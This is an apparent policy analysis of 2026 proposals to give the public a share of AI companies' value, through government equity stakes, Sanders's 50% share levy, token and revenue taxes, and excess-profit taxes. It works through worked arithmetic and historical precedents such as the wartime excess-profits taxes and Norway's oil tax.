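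Altman had reportedly raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies "could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner" of the companies. Asked whether people would get dividends, he said, "We'll see" (Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026). His remarks surprised some of the companies. Industry sources suspected that Altman had given Trump the idea to protect OpenAI, and one said, "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you" (Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

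The 5% figure became public on July 2, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested it in early conversations with officials. According to Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, each leading American AI company would put 5% of its equity into a fund similar to Alaska's Permanent Fund, and the plan might need an act of Congress. The shares could also go into Trump Accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

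It is unclear how voluntary such a gift would have been. The government had just lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners it approved. A company can't easily refuse an official whose permission it needs to sell its product. The company might also hope that the government would regulate it more gently after taking a stake.

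No deal had followed by early December. In an interview that TIME published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI labs but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. Anthropic has since set aside 5% of its shares, but in a fund that it owns. The government also has nowhere to put donated shares. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* (Leddy) that an executive order cannot create one.

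### The Intel stake

Trump's model is the government's stake in the American chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.87 billion in total, for 9.9% of the company (Mancini, *Trump Says He ‘Would Have Loved’ an Nvidia Stake*). Intel was already due $5.7 billion of that in grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories, and the other $3.2 billion under a separate program called Secure Enclave (IBTimes UK, *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, 2026). The stake is passive, with no seat on the board.

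By May 2026 the government's shares were worth more than $50 billion, over 5.6 times what it paid, and Trump said he "should have asked for more" (Malay Mail, 2026). He told TIME in September that the stake had made about $60 billion. He has said the government could raise cash by selling the stake slowly. If it sold 5% of a $60 billion holding each year, it would raise $3 billion a year, or about $9 for each of an assumed 340 million Americans.

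Intel is a weaker precedent for the 5% plan than Trump suggests, because Intel received money for its shares. Under OpenAI's idea, the companies would receive only goodwill. Canada's recent deal with the Toronto AI developer Cohere is closer to Intel's. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*. A government that buys shares has to find the money, but the company has a good reason to agree and nobody can call the deal confiscation.

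The Intel deal became one of many. The Cato Institute counted roughly 20 companies in which the Trump administration held stakes in June, according to Fortune (2026), and 41 by the beginning of December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not approve these investments.

### Who would owe the 50% levy

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It is a share levy, a tax that companies pay by handing over shares instead of cash. A company would owe it if it took in more than $200 million a year from any of four kinds of AI business:

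- *AI data centers.* These are sites used to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each, even if it does no AI work.
- *AI computing infrastructure.* This covers chips, computers, networking equipment and storage that will go into AI data centers or will train or run models at scale.
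- *AI services.* This means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that number every year as training methods improve.
- *Advanced robotics.* This means machines that use AI to work partly or fully on their own in commercial or industrial jobs. There is no minimum amount of computing.

The levy would apply to far more than the companies that build chatbots, including Nvidia, the large cloud companies and perhaps a manufacturer of self-driving tractors. The definition covers "any corporation or partnership", including foreign ones, so Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, would appear to owe the US Treasury a 50 percent stake, though the US government would have no obvious way to collect it.

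The $200 million trigger is very low for this industry. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so it takes in $200 million in a little over a day. The levy is a percentage of a company's shares, so a company that loses money owes the same percentage as a profitable one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes it as a tax on gross receipts, but receipts determine only which companies owe it.

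Because the rate jumps from 0% to 50% at the trigger, a company just below the trigger has a strong reason to stay there. For example, an AI start-up valued at 20 times its annual receipts would be worth $4 billion with receipts of $200 million, and would owe nothing. If its receipts were slightly higher, its owners would keep half, or about $2 billion. Their share would not return to $4 billion until receipts reached $400 million.

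### How a company would pay

The company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held exactly half of every class of share. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. The company would have to issue the shares regardless of what its charter said.

The bill's share requirement would be simple for an ordinary company but puzzling for Anthropic, whose founders control a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The bill seems to require a second share of the same class for the Treasury, but two shares cannot each carry 50.1% of the votes.

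The levy is "one-time" only for shares that exist when a company first owes it. Whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to issue the same number again for the public. Larch, the invented company worth $1,000 billion, shows what that does. After the levy it has 20 billion shares worth $50 each, and the public owns 10 billion of them. Larch then wants to raise $10 billion from new investors:

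- Larch sells 202 million shares at $49.50, which raises $10 billion, and issues another 202 million to the public.
- Larch is now worth $1,010 billion, divided among 20.4 billion shares at $49.50.
- The public's shares are worth 10.202 billion × $49.50 = $505 billion, a gain of $5 billion.
- The original owners' shares are worth 10 billion × $49.50 = $495 billion, a loss of $5 billion.

Half of the money raised ends up with the public. The original owners break even only if Larch can use the $10 billion to build something worth $20 billion. If Larch borrowed the $10 billion instead, the owners would gain from any project worth more than it cost. The bill would therefore push AI companies toward debt, which is a dangerous way to fund an industry whose leading companies still lose money.

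### Closing the ways out

Several rules are meant to stop companies from avoiding the levy. A company could not pay with shares it had bought back, and buybacks would not reduce what it owed. Companies under common control would count as one for the $200 million test. Any business whose yearly purchases of AI products exceeded an indexed threshold, currently a little over $30 million, would have to report its suppliers to the tax authorities, who could check those reports against what the suppliers declared.

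Moving abroad would also be difficult. After a foreign takeover of an American AI company, US tax law would still treat the combined company as American if the AI company's old shareholders held more than half of it. The same would apply if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets or income was American. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt.

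The penalty for underpaying the tax is severe and unclear. It appears to be designed to raise the public's stake from 50% to 60%, so a company with 100 existing shares would issue 150 new ones instead of 100 (150 ÷ 250 = 60%). But the text adds the penalty to the original tax. A company that handed over nothing would owe the 100 shares plus a penalty of 150, and the public would hold 71% (250 ÷ 350). The bill also sets a fixed $1 million penalty for failing to file a return, though Leddy describes it as the penalty for failing to pay.

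### Ninety days to split

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days of the law's passage, or of first meeting the definition. The AI company could not run any other business, own shares in one, lend to one, or form a joint venture or share a director with one. No company in another line of business could own it.

Sanders wants the public to own half of Google's AI business without owning half of its advertising business. But the two are hard to separate, because Google's search results come partly from its AI models and the same data centers run both businesses. Microsoft, which sells Windows and Office, would have to give up its shares in OpenAI. The ban on shared directors would also end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its Foundation, which is one of the stronger grounds for criticizing OpenAI's present structure.

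Ninety days is not a realistic deadline for a company to separate its AI business. The Bell System telephone monopoly agreed to its break-up in January 1982 and had two years to carry it out. The levy would fall due at the deadline even if a company had not finished, and the bill does not specify whose shares the company would hand over if the separate AI business did not yet exist.

### The commission

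A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage and vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the speaker of the House the other three, so the minority party would write none, although Sanders's office has described the lists as bipartisan.

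The commission would put its own representatives on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue them for pursuing these goals at the company's expense. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not pass one alone. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his Senate office, Sanders said that people "must have the ability to slow it down".

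### What each plan would pay

Sanders's office estimated in June that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 a year for each of 340 million Americans. Reason's headline gives the payment as $1,000 a month, which would cost about $4.1 trillion in the first year, most of the fund.

A 5% stake in OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion would be worth $42.6 billion. At the same 5% payout rate, it would pay $2.13 billion a year, or about $6 per person. The table applies that rate to other combinations, using OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic's market value of $1.66 trillion on December 4. For Sanders's estimate, it uses a total value of $14 trillion, inferred from his figure of $7 trillion for half.

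| Stake | Value of stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852bn | $42.6bn | $2.1bn | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25tn | $62.5bn | $3.1bn | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $145.5bn | $7.3bn | $21 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700bn | $35bn | $103 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1,455bn | $73bn | $214 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7,000bn | $350bn | $1,029 |

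The number of companies included matters about as much as the size of the stake. A 50 percent stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would supply only a fifth of Sanders's $7 trillion, even at their much higher December valuations. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and from the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Microsoft. Nobody will know what those AI businesses are worth until they are separated from their parent companies.

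The $7 trillion figure is also correct only if share prices would not react. Investors would probably pay less for a company in which a public commission held half the votes and claimed half of any new money. If the total value fell by 20% (an assumed figure), the fund would start at $5.6 trillion and the payment would be $824.

According to the release, if the companies lost value they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in the sense that the Treasury would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would own half of every company and so would bear half of any loss. If AI shares fell by half, the yearly payment would fall to about $515.

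### Where the cash would come from

Most of the companies could not pay dividends on this scale. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, about a sixth of all US corporate profits, because private shareholders would get the same amount as the public. Anthropic would have to pay 5% of $1.66 trillion, or $83 billion a year, more than its annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third-quarter pace. Fortune reported that OpenAI's documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone.

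The commission could sell shares. Annual sales of $350 billion would each be more than three times what Anthropic raised in its record-setting listing, and buyers would know the next sale was coming. Selling 5% of the holding each year would reduce the public's stake from 50% to 47.5% after one year, and the commission could then no longer block decisions by itself. After ten years the stake would be 50% × 0.95¹⁰ = 29.9%. The yearly payment would stay the same in dollars only if share prices rose by about 5% a year.

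Congress could also borrow the money and keep the shares. Taxpayers would then be betting that AI shares would gain more than the interest on the debt.

The bill leaves this choice open. It provides that no payment "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, which protects the stake but produces no cash. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund "would pay out" 5% a year, but the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate that amount. Congress would have to vote for the money each year and decide how much went directly to people and how much to health care, education or housing. Alaska's dividend was in a similar position, and residents have received less than the formula amount every year since 2016.

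The 5% plan has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI would have to pay its shareholders $42.6 billion a year in total for the public to receive $2.13 billion in dividends. Selling $2.13 billion of shares would be much easier, at least after OpenAI is listed.

### Who made AI valuable

Sanders mainly argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity". The bill calls AI a public resource that gets its value from books, songs, journalism, code, research and conversations. It cites existing state funds, including Alaska's, and the release from Sanders's office also mentions Norway's.

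DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway owned or at least controlled their oil before anyone pumped it. Most of the material that went into AI models belongs to authors, musicians and programmers rather than the public, so an argument based on that material might justify paying them instead of everyone equally. Many of them are not Americans and would get nothing from the fund. The argument also fits some of the companies on the list better than others. A developer that trained its models on the internet owes far more to the people who wrote it than a company that makes cooling equipment for data centers does.

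A better argument for a public stake is insurance, which doesn't depend on who wrote what. If AI moves income from workers to owners, workers need a share of the ownership. This reasoning gives no particular number, but it suggests that neither $6 nor $1,029 a year is enough to matter to someone who has lost a job.

### Incentives to invest

Skeptics quoted in NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* argue that federal involvement would stifle the companies' innovation and growth. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

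A levy on existing shares does not by itself discourage work that is already finished. Data centers that have been built would still be worth running for half the profit. The harm comes from what founders and investors expect afterward. A founder choosing what kind of company to start would know that success in AI meant losing half of it, while success in medicine or entertainment did not. Investors might also wonder whether Congress, having taken half once, would later take more.

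A 5% gift would do little harm of this kind. It would take a twentieth of existing owners' stake, less than the owners of many AI companies give up in a single financing round. Two law professors have proposed a tax payable in stock, and one of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, says in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that it would not give the government control either. A smaller levy on the shares of every large company, not only those in AI, would raise far more than OpenAI's idea without making AI a worse business to enter than others.

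### A government that regulates what it owns

DeHaven told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and that the trouble starts when the referee "has a personal stake in the teams". The government buys AI services, taxes the companies, investigates them and can sue them. If it owned part of OpenAI but none of a competitor, the competitor would have reason to doubt the fairness of every decision about a contract or an export license.

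This worry applies to both the 5% and 50% proposals, but the amounts differ greatly. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund under the Sanders bill would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $103 per person. Under the 5% plan for OpenAI alone, people would lose 63 cents each. A large dividend would give voters a direct interest in high AI share prices, which could make safety rules less popular just as the companies became powerful enough to need them. In June, Trump described a related effect as an advantage, saying that if people benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

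Sanders would answer that his commission exists to put safety first, and that its voting power would give the public influence that a passive 5% stake could not. But the commission's representatives would all have the same instructions and would sit on the boards of competing companies. American antitrust law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competitors, because the companies might coordinate. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that the bill's ban on coordination would be hard to enforce when every representative has the same goals. This seems right, because if the commission decided that models needed six more months of testing, it would presumably vote that way at every company, and it is hard to see how that differs from coordinating them. Some people worried about a race between AI developers would welcome that coordination.

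The Decoder raises another danger, that a government with a large stake would use public money to rescue a failing AI company, as governments rescued banks in 2008. The bill bans using the fund's assets for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one out of the general budget. It would be more tempted to do so if 340 million people had been expecting a dividend.

### Would the levy be a taking?

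The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts do not normally treat taxes as takings, which helps explain why the bill calls its levy an excise tax. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), the Supreme Court left open the possibility of striking down a tax so arbitrary that it was really confiscation, but challengers have very rarely won on that ground.

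Opponents would have a stronger takings claim than usual, because the government would be demanding particular property instead of money. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government owed compensation to raisin growers it had required to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year. The raisin rule was a price support, not a tax, so the case would not settle the question. Opponents could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, which would need apportionment, as Altman's land tax would.

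Shareholders might have trouble bringing a lawsuit themselves. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and a large shareholder sued over the dilution. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue. Under the Sanders bill, the commission would hold half the votes at any company considering a suit, so a company would be wise to file before the levy took effect.

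If the challengers won, the government would owe roughly what the shares were worth, so compensation could cost about as much as the fund had gained. The 5% plan avoids these problems as long as the companies actually agree to it.

### Giving people the shares

The government could pass the shares on to citizens instead of keeping them. At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per person for 340 million people. A 50% stake in the companies in Sanders's estimate would be worth about $20,600 per person.

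As under Altman's plan, a later Congress could not easily take the shares back, but people short of money would probably sell first. Officials would have no portfolio to protect. But nobody could vote the shares as a block, so the public would not get the influence over AI companies that Sanders wants. Babies born the next year would receive nothing unless the companies gave more shares, while a permanent fund could pay them too.

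Trump Accounts would reach only children, so an office worker without children who lost a job to AI would get nothing. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. This would target the money better, but someone would have to decide which jobs count as exposed, and the list could change with each model release.

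In Britain, the Labour politician Liam Byrne has argued for combining the two approaches, with a sovereign wealth fund that would help every citizen build capital of their own. Britain would find it harder than the United States to fill such a fund with AI shares, because its best-known AI lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. A British fund would probably have to buy AI shares on the open market.

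### Prospects in Congress

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November midterm elections, but the bill will expire with the old Congress in early January, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it. He said in June that it was not odd for him to be close to Sanders on this subject, but he has not suggested anything nearly as large as taking half of the industry.

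On November 23 Trump told CNBC that he "would have loved" a stake in Nvidia but did not want to get sued. By December 1 Semafor was reporting that he was considering one. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the stakes the government already holds.

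## Taxes on AI revenue and on excess profits

A tax on revenue or profit raises cash within months, unlike a share levy, and avoids the apportionment problem of a national land tax. The 2026 proposals mostly start with a small levy on AI companies' sales, while economists tend to prefer a steeper tax on profits above a normal return.

### Amodei's 3%

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" that would send 3% of the revenue from AI models to the government to redistribute. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually bill by them, but the tax would apply to revenue, not to the number of tokens. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," Amodei said, according to The Decoder.

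At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $107.8 billion a year, so a 3% tax on their revenue would raise $3.23 billion, or about $9.50 for each of an assumed 340 million Americans. The estimate includes sales to foreign customers, which a US law might exempt, and excludes Google, Microsoft and other sellers, which don't publish comparable figures. If those other sellers had twice the AI revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, taxing all these companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would raise about $29 per person. Paying every American $1,000 a year from a 3% tax would require $11.3 trillion in annual AI revenue, about 35% of current US GDP.

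Amodei's later proposals have been less specific. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes his January proposal for a progressive tax, either general or aimed at AI companies' outsize profits. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended ways to slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which tops up the income of people forced into lower-paid work. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would add long-term support such as a basic income, financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He gave no rate, base or trigger for these taxes.

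The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay mentions levies on tokens, computing or revenue only for its worst case, in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks. The US peak was about 25%, in 1933, and the rate was 4.3% when the framework came out. Even for that case, Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", though it was willing to pay its "fair share". This position is much weaker than the title of Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (2026) suggests.

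### Who pays when margins are thin

If prices stay the same, a revenue tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin. The reseller in this table and Larch are both invented.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | 3% levy | Levy ÷ profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, year 6 | $300bn | $150bn | $9bn | 6% |
| Larch, year 1 | $100bn | $20bn | $3bn | 15% |
| Reseller with a 5% margin | $1bn | $50m | $30m | 60% |
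| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | −$567m | $509m | loss grows to $1,076m |

The levy takes the smallest share from the most profitable company, which is the reverse of a windfall schedule.

A seller with thin margins can't absorb a revenue tax for long, so it has to raise prices. To keep $100 after a 3% tax, it must charge 100 ÷ 0.97 = $103.09. Its customers, including hospitals, schools and small firms, would then bear the tax. They might instead switch to a model they can run on their own computers, if the tax doesn't cover it. But a company that has already sold all its computing capacity is probably charging as much as customers will pay, so it would have to take the tax out of its profits.

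A simple revenue tax charges the same product more than once. Suppose a coding start-up pays an AI developer $80 for access to a model and sells its own product for $100. A 3% tax on both sales comes to $5.40, whereas a developer selling the same product directly would owe $3. This favors large companies that build both the model and the product. Value-added taxes avoid the problem by giving each seller credit for the tax its suppliers have paid.

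### A rate that follows unemployment

The most developed bill of 2026 is U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced on August 6. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would owe the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process and 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with affiliates. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that using both calculations would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

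PolicyRisk reads the token test as also covering companies that use AI heavily in their own products. Under this reading, a hypothetical company that sold $10 billion of AI services and processed another $30 billion worth of tokens for its own search engine would owe 0.02 × 40 = $0.8 billion instead of 0.03 × 10 = $0.3 billion. However, the sponsors' summary refers to tokens that companies "sell", which might exclude those processed for the search engine.

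The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they increase when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company using the model would pay, but only if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That condition would be hard to enforce, because companies rarely have to prove why they bought software.

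The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. At an assumed $70,000 per job, $3.23 billion would pay for about 46,000 jobs. A one-point rise in unemployment puts roughly 1.7 million Americans out of work. Hiring them all would cost $119 billion, more than the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so no tax rate could cover it at present. The program would work on the scale its sponsors describe only if AI revenue grew many times over.

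Casar expects that growth, and argues that taxing AI directly "ties the solution to the problem" better than taxing corporate profits. But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. It reached 14.7% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and a similar shock would raise the tax on AI companies that had displaced no workers, unless the Treasury used its power to suspend the tax in a national emergency. The bill had four sponsors by late August, all Democrats, and will expire when this Congress ends in January.

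Several other senators and representatives have proposed taxes on AI:

- In March, Senator Brian Schatz planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*. Non-deductible means that companies couldn't subtract it from their taxable profit. A deductible 3% levy would cost a profitable company only 0.03 × 0.79 = 2.4% of revenue after the 21% corporate tax.
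- Senator Ron Wyden's staff proposed a tax on the gross receipts of companies that run US data centers, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.
- Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 per American.

### Setting a normal return

A tax on excess profits requires a definition of normal profit. In the Second World War, American companies could use either their average profit in the years before the war or a percentage of their invested capital, according to Tax Notes (2022). The Senate Finance Committee's *The Second Revenue Bill of 1940* (1940) set that percentage at 8%.

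Suppose Larch faces a 50% tax on excess profits in year 6, when it earns $150 billion on $400 billion of invested capital. Its only earlier profit figure is the $20 billion it earned in year 1.

- Against its earlier profit: 150 − 20 = $130 billion of excess, and a tax of $65 billion
- Against an 8% return, or $32 billion: $118 billion of excess, and a tax of $59 billion

Larch would choose the 8% return. It would keep $91 billion before other taxes, and the tax would take 39% of its profit.

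Economists like this kind of tax because it should not discourage useful investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, use the term "rents" for profits above what investors needed to go ahead, and a company that keeps only part of its rents would still have made the investment. But rents are hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in AI and nine fail. The survivor earns $8 billion a year, an 80% return on its own capital but only 8% on the $100 billion that the ten invested. The tax would treat $7.2 billion of this as excess and take $3.6 billion, so investors as a group would earn 4.4%. If they had expected that, some would not have invested.

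Capital is also hard to measure for AI companies because they spend heavily on research, which accountants often treat as a yearly cost rather than as capital. If Larch had spent a total of $200 billion on research and could count it as capital, its normal return would rise by $16 billion and its tax would fall to $51 billion, ignoring any write-offs of that research.

### The wartime taxes and the oil windfall

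In 1917 Congress taxed profits above a normal return of 7% to 9% on invested capital, at rates of 20% to 60%, according to the encyclopedia entry *Excess Profits Tax*. Treasury Secretary Carter Glass complained in 1919 that the tax "encourages wasteful expenditure", as the Tax Foundation recounts, and Congress repealed it in 1921. It brought the tax back in 1940 at rates of 25% to 50%, and later raised the rate to 95%. In fiscal 1945 the tax yielded roughly $11 billion, about a quarter of federal receipts.

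So a tax like this can raise a great deal of money. But the government was the largest customer of many of the companies paying it, and they could hardly move abroad during a world war. Glass's complaint also became more serious at higher rates. At 95%, a company that spent an extra dollar on advertising gave up only 5 cents of after-tax profit.

The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of 1980 did much worse. It was an excise on the gap between the market price of oil and a base price that rose with inflation. For example, at an assumed rate of 70%, the tax on a barrel selling for $35 with a base price of $15 would be 0.70 × $20 = $14. If the market price fell to $18 while the base price rose to $19, the tax would be zero, although the market price had fallen by only about half.

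The crude oil windfall profit tax raised $80 billion between 1980 and 1988, about a fifth of the $393 billion forecast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. After subtracting the income tax that oil companies saved by deducting it, the tax raised $38 billion, compared with a forecast of $175 billion. Tax Notes blamed the shortfall mainly on low oil prices and said rising base prices made it worse. The law scheduled a phase-out once the tax had raised $227.3 billion net, according to Belal and Clark's *Windfall Profit Tax Liability for 1980*, but Congress repealed the tax in 1988, when it had raised far less.

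An excess profits tax on AI would be just as sensitive to a bad forecast. If competition held Larch's year 6 revenue to $240 billion instead of $300 billion and its costs stayed the same, its profit would be $90 billion and its excess profit 90 − 32 = $58 billion. The 20% shortfall in revenue would roughly halve the tax, and a government that had already promised people a payment would have to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

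### Norway shares the losses

Norway has levied a special tax on oil companies since 1975 and has kept their combined tax rate at 78% since the 1990s. Ordinary company tax makes up 22 points of this and the special tax the other 56. Since 2022 the special tax has been based on cash flow, so companies deduct investments in the year they make them. If the result is a loss, the state pays them the tax value of that loss the following year.

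If a company spends $1 billion on an oil field and later sells $3 billion of oil, the state in effect contributes $560 million at the start and collects $1.68 billion at the end, ignoring running costs and the ordinary tax. The company puts in $440 million and gets back $1.32 billion, so it still triples its money. If the field is dry, the state loses its $560 million. A project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing with it, which helps explain why a 78% rate has lasted so long without driving the industry away.

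Korinek and Lockwood say a tax on rents needs this symmetry between gains and losses, which is hard to achieve in practice. It would be even harder for AI. If OpenAI's tax loss had matched its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, a Norwegian refund would have cost taxpayers 0.56 × 10.9 = $6.1 billion in three months. Few legislators would vote for that. They could instead let the company carry the loss forward with interest. At 8% a year, the loss would shelter 10.9 × 1.08⁵ = $16 billion of profit from tax five years later. A company that eventually succeeds would do about as well as with a refund, but one that goes bankrupt would get nothing.

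### Profits that move, and profits that land elsewhere

AI profits are easier to shift abroad than oil profits because a company can transfer legal ownership of a model to a subsidiary in a lower-tax country such as Ireland. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services to Americans and spends $4 billion providing them. If a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax rate owns the model and charges the US business $5 billion in royalties, the US profit falls from $6 billion to $1 billion. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other market prices. But nobody sells ownership of a leading AI model on an open market, so the authorities would have little to compare the royalty with.

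A steep tax would make moving profits to low-tax countries more tempting. Moving a dollar of profit from the US, where the rate is 21%, to a country with a 5% rate saves 16 cents. If the US added a 50% tax on excess profits, the same move would save 66 cents.

Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon-Lin (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, found that multinationals report excess profits in the places one would expect if they were shifting profits. They propose calculating a group's excess profit from its worldwide accounts and dividing it among countries according to sales. They estimate that a 10% tax of this kind on all multinationals would add 16% to the world's corporate tax revenue. Under this method, if 40% of Larch's sales were in the United States, the US would tax 0.40 × 118 = $47 billion of Larch's excess profit in year 6, wherever the company had booked it. Hebous, in *Has the Time Come for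 Excess Profit Taxes?*, warns that a country acting alone would face the same profit shifting and tax competition as it does with corporate tax.

Deductions can also temporarily eliminate taxable profits. US law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips immediately. A company with $100 billion in revenue, $50 billion in running costs and $60 billion in new chips (assumed figures) would report a $38 billion profit to investors if it spread the cost of the chips over five years, but a $10 billion loss to the tax authorities. The tax comes due later, but a company that buys more chips every year can keep postponing it.

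Wyden and Senator Mark Warner want to end this deduction for data centers, according to Leddy. The Tax Foundation objects that doing so could push data centers abroad, and recommends taxing the resulting profits. A tax on rents needs an immediate deduction, as in Norway, as long as companies can't also deduct the interest on money they borrowed for the equipment. Korinek and Lockwood point out that combining the two deductions can turn the tax into a subsidy. Limiting the interest deduction therefore looks like a better fix than ending immediate deductions.

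The profits may also end up with someone other than the AI developer. Suppose a developer receives $100 from customers and spends $60 on computing and $40 on other costs. The cloud company pays $40 of that $60 to a chip maker, whose chips cost $15 to produce. The developer has no profit to tax, and the chip maker has $25. An excess profits tax limited to AI developers would raise nothing here, so the tax should cover every industry. Korinek and Lockwood likewise see the rents of computing hardware producers as a good thing to tax. But the US would have difficulty taxing chip makers based abroad. The tax would also miss gains that competition forces the developer's customers to pass on as lower prices.

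### The 15% minimum tax

About 140 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a multinational pays less somewhere, its home country can collect the difference, and if the home country doesn't, other countries where it operates can. The rule covers multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, which Anthropic and OpenAI far exceed.

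The Trump administration rejected other countries' top-up taxes on American companies, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with a US parent from both kinds. A country where an American group books its profits can still charge its own 15% minimum tax on them, and many do. The US has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at 12.6% before credits for foreign tax.

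On the $5 billion of royalties in the example, an American group would pay the 5% country $0.25 billion. The US would charge 0.126 × 5 = $0.63 billion, less a credit for 90% of the foreign tax, which leaves $0.405 billion. The total is $0.655 billion, or 13.1% of the royalties, compared with $0.75 billion under the international rule. The gap is small here, but the US rule averages a company's foreign income, so tax paid in high-tax countries can offset the US tax it would otherwise owe on profits in a tax haven.

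Even without the exemption, a 15% floor would do little to protect a steep excess profits tax, because a company would still save 56 cents on each dollar it moved out of reach of a combined 71% rate.

### What economists recommend

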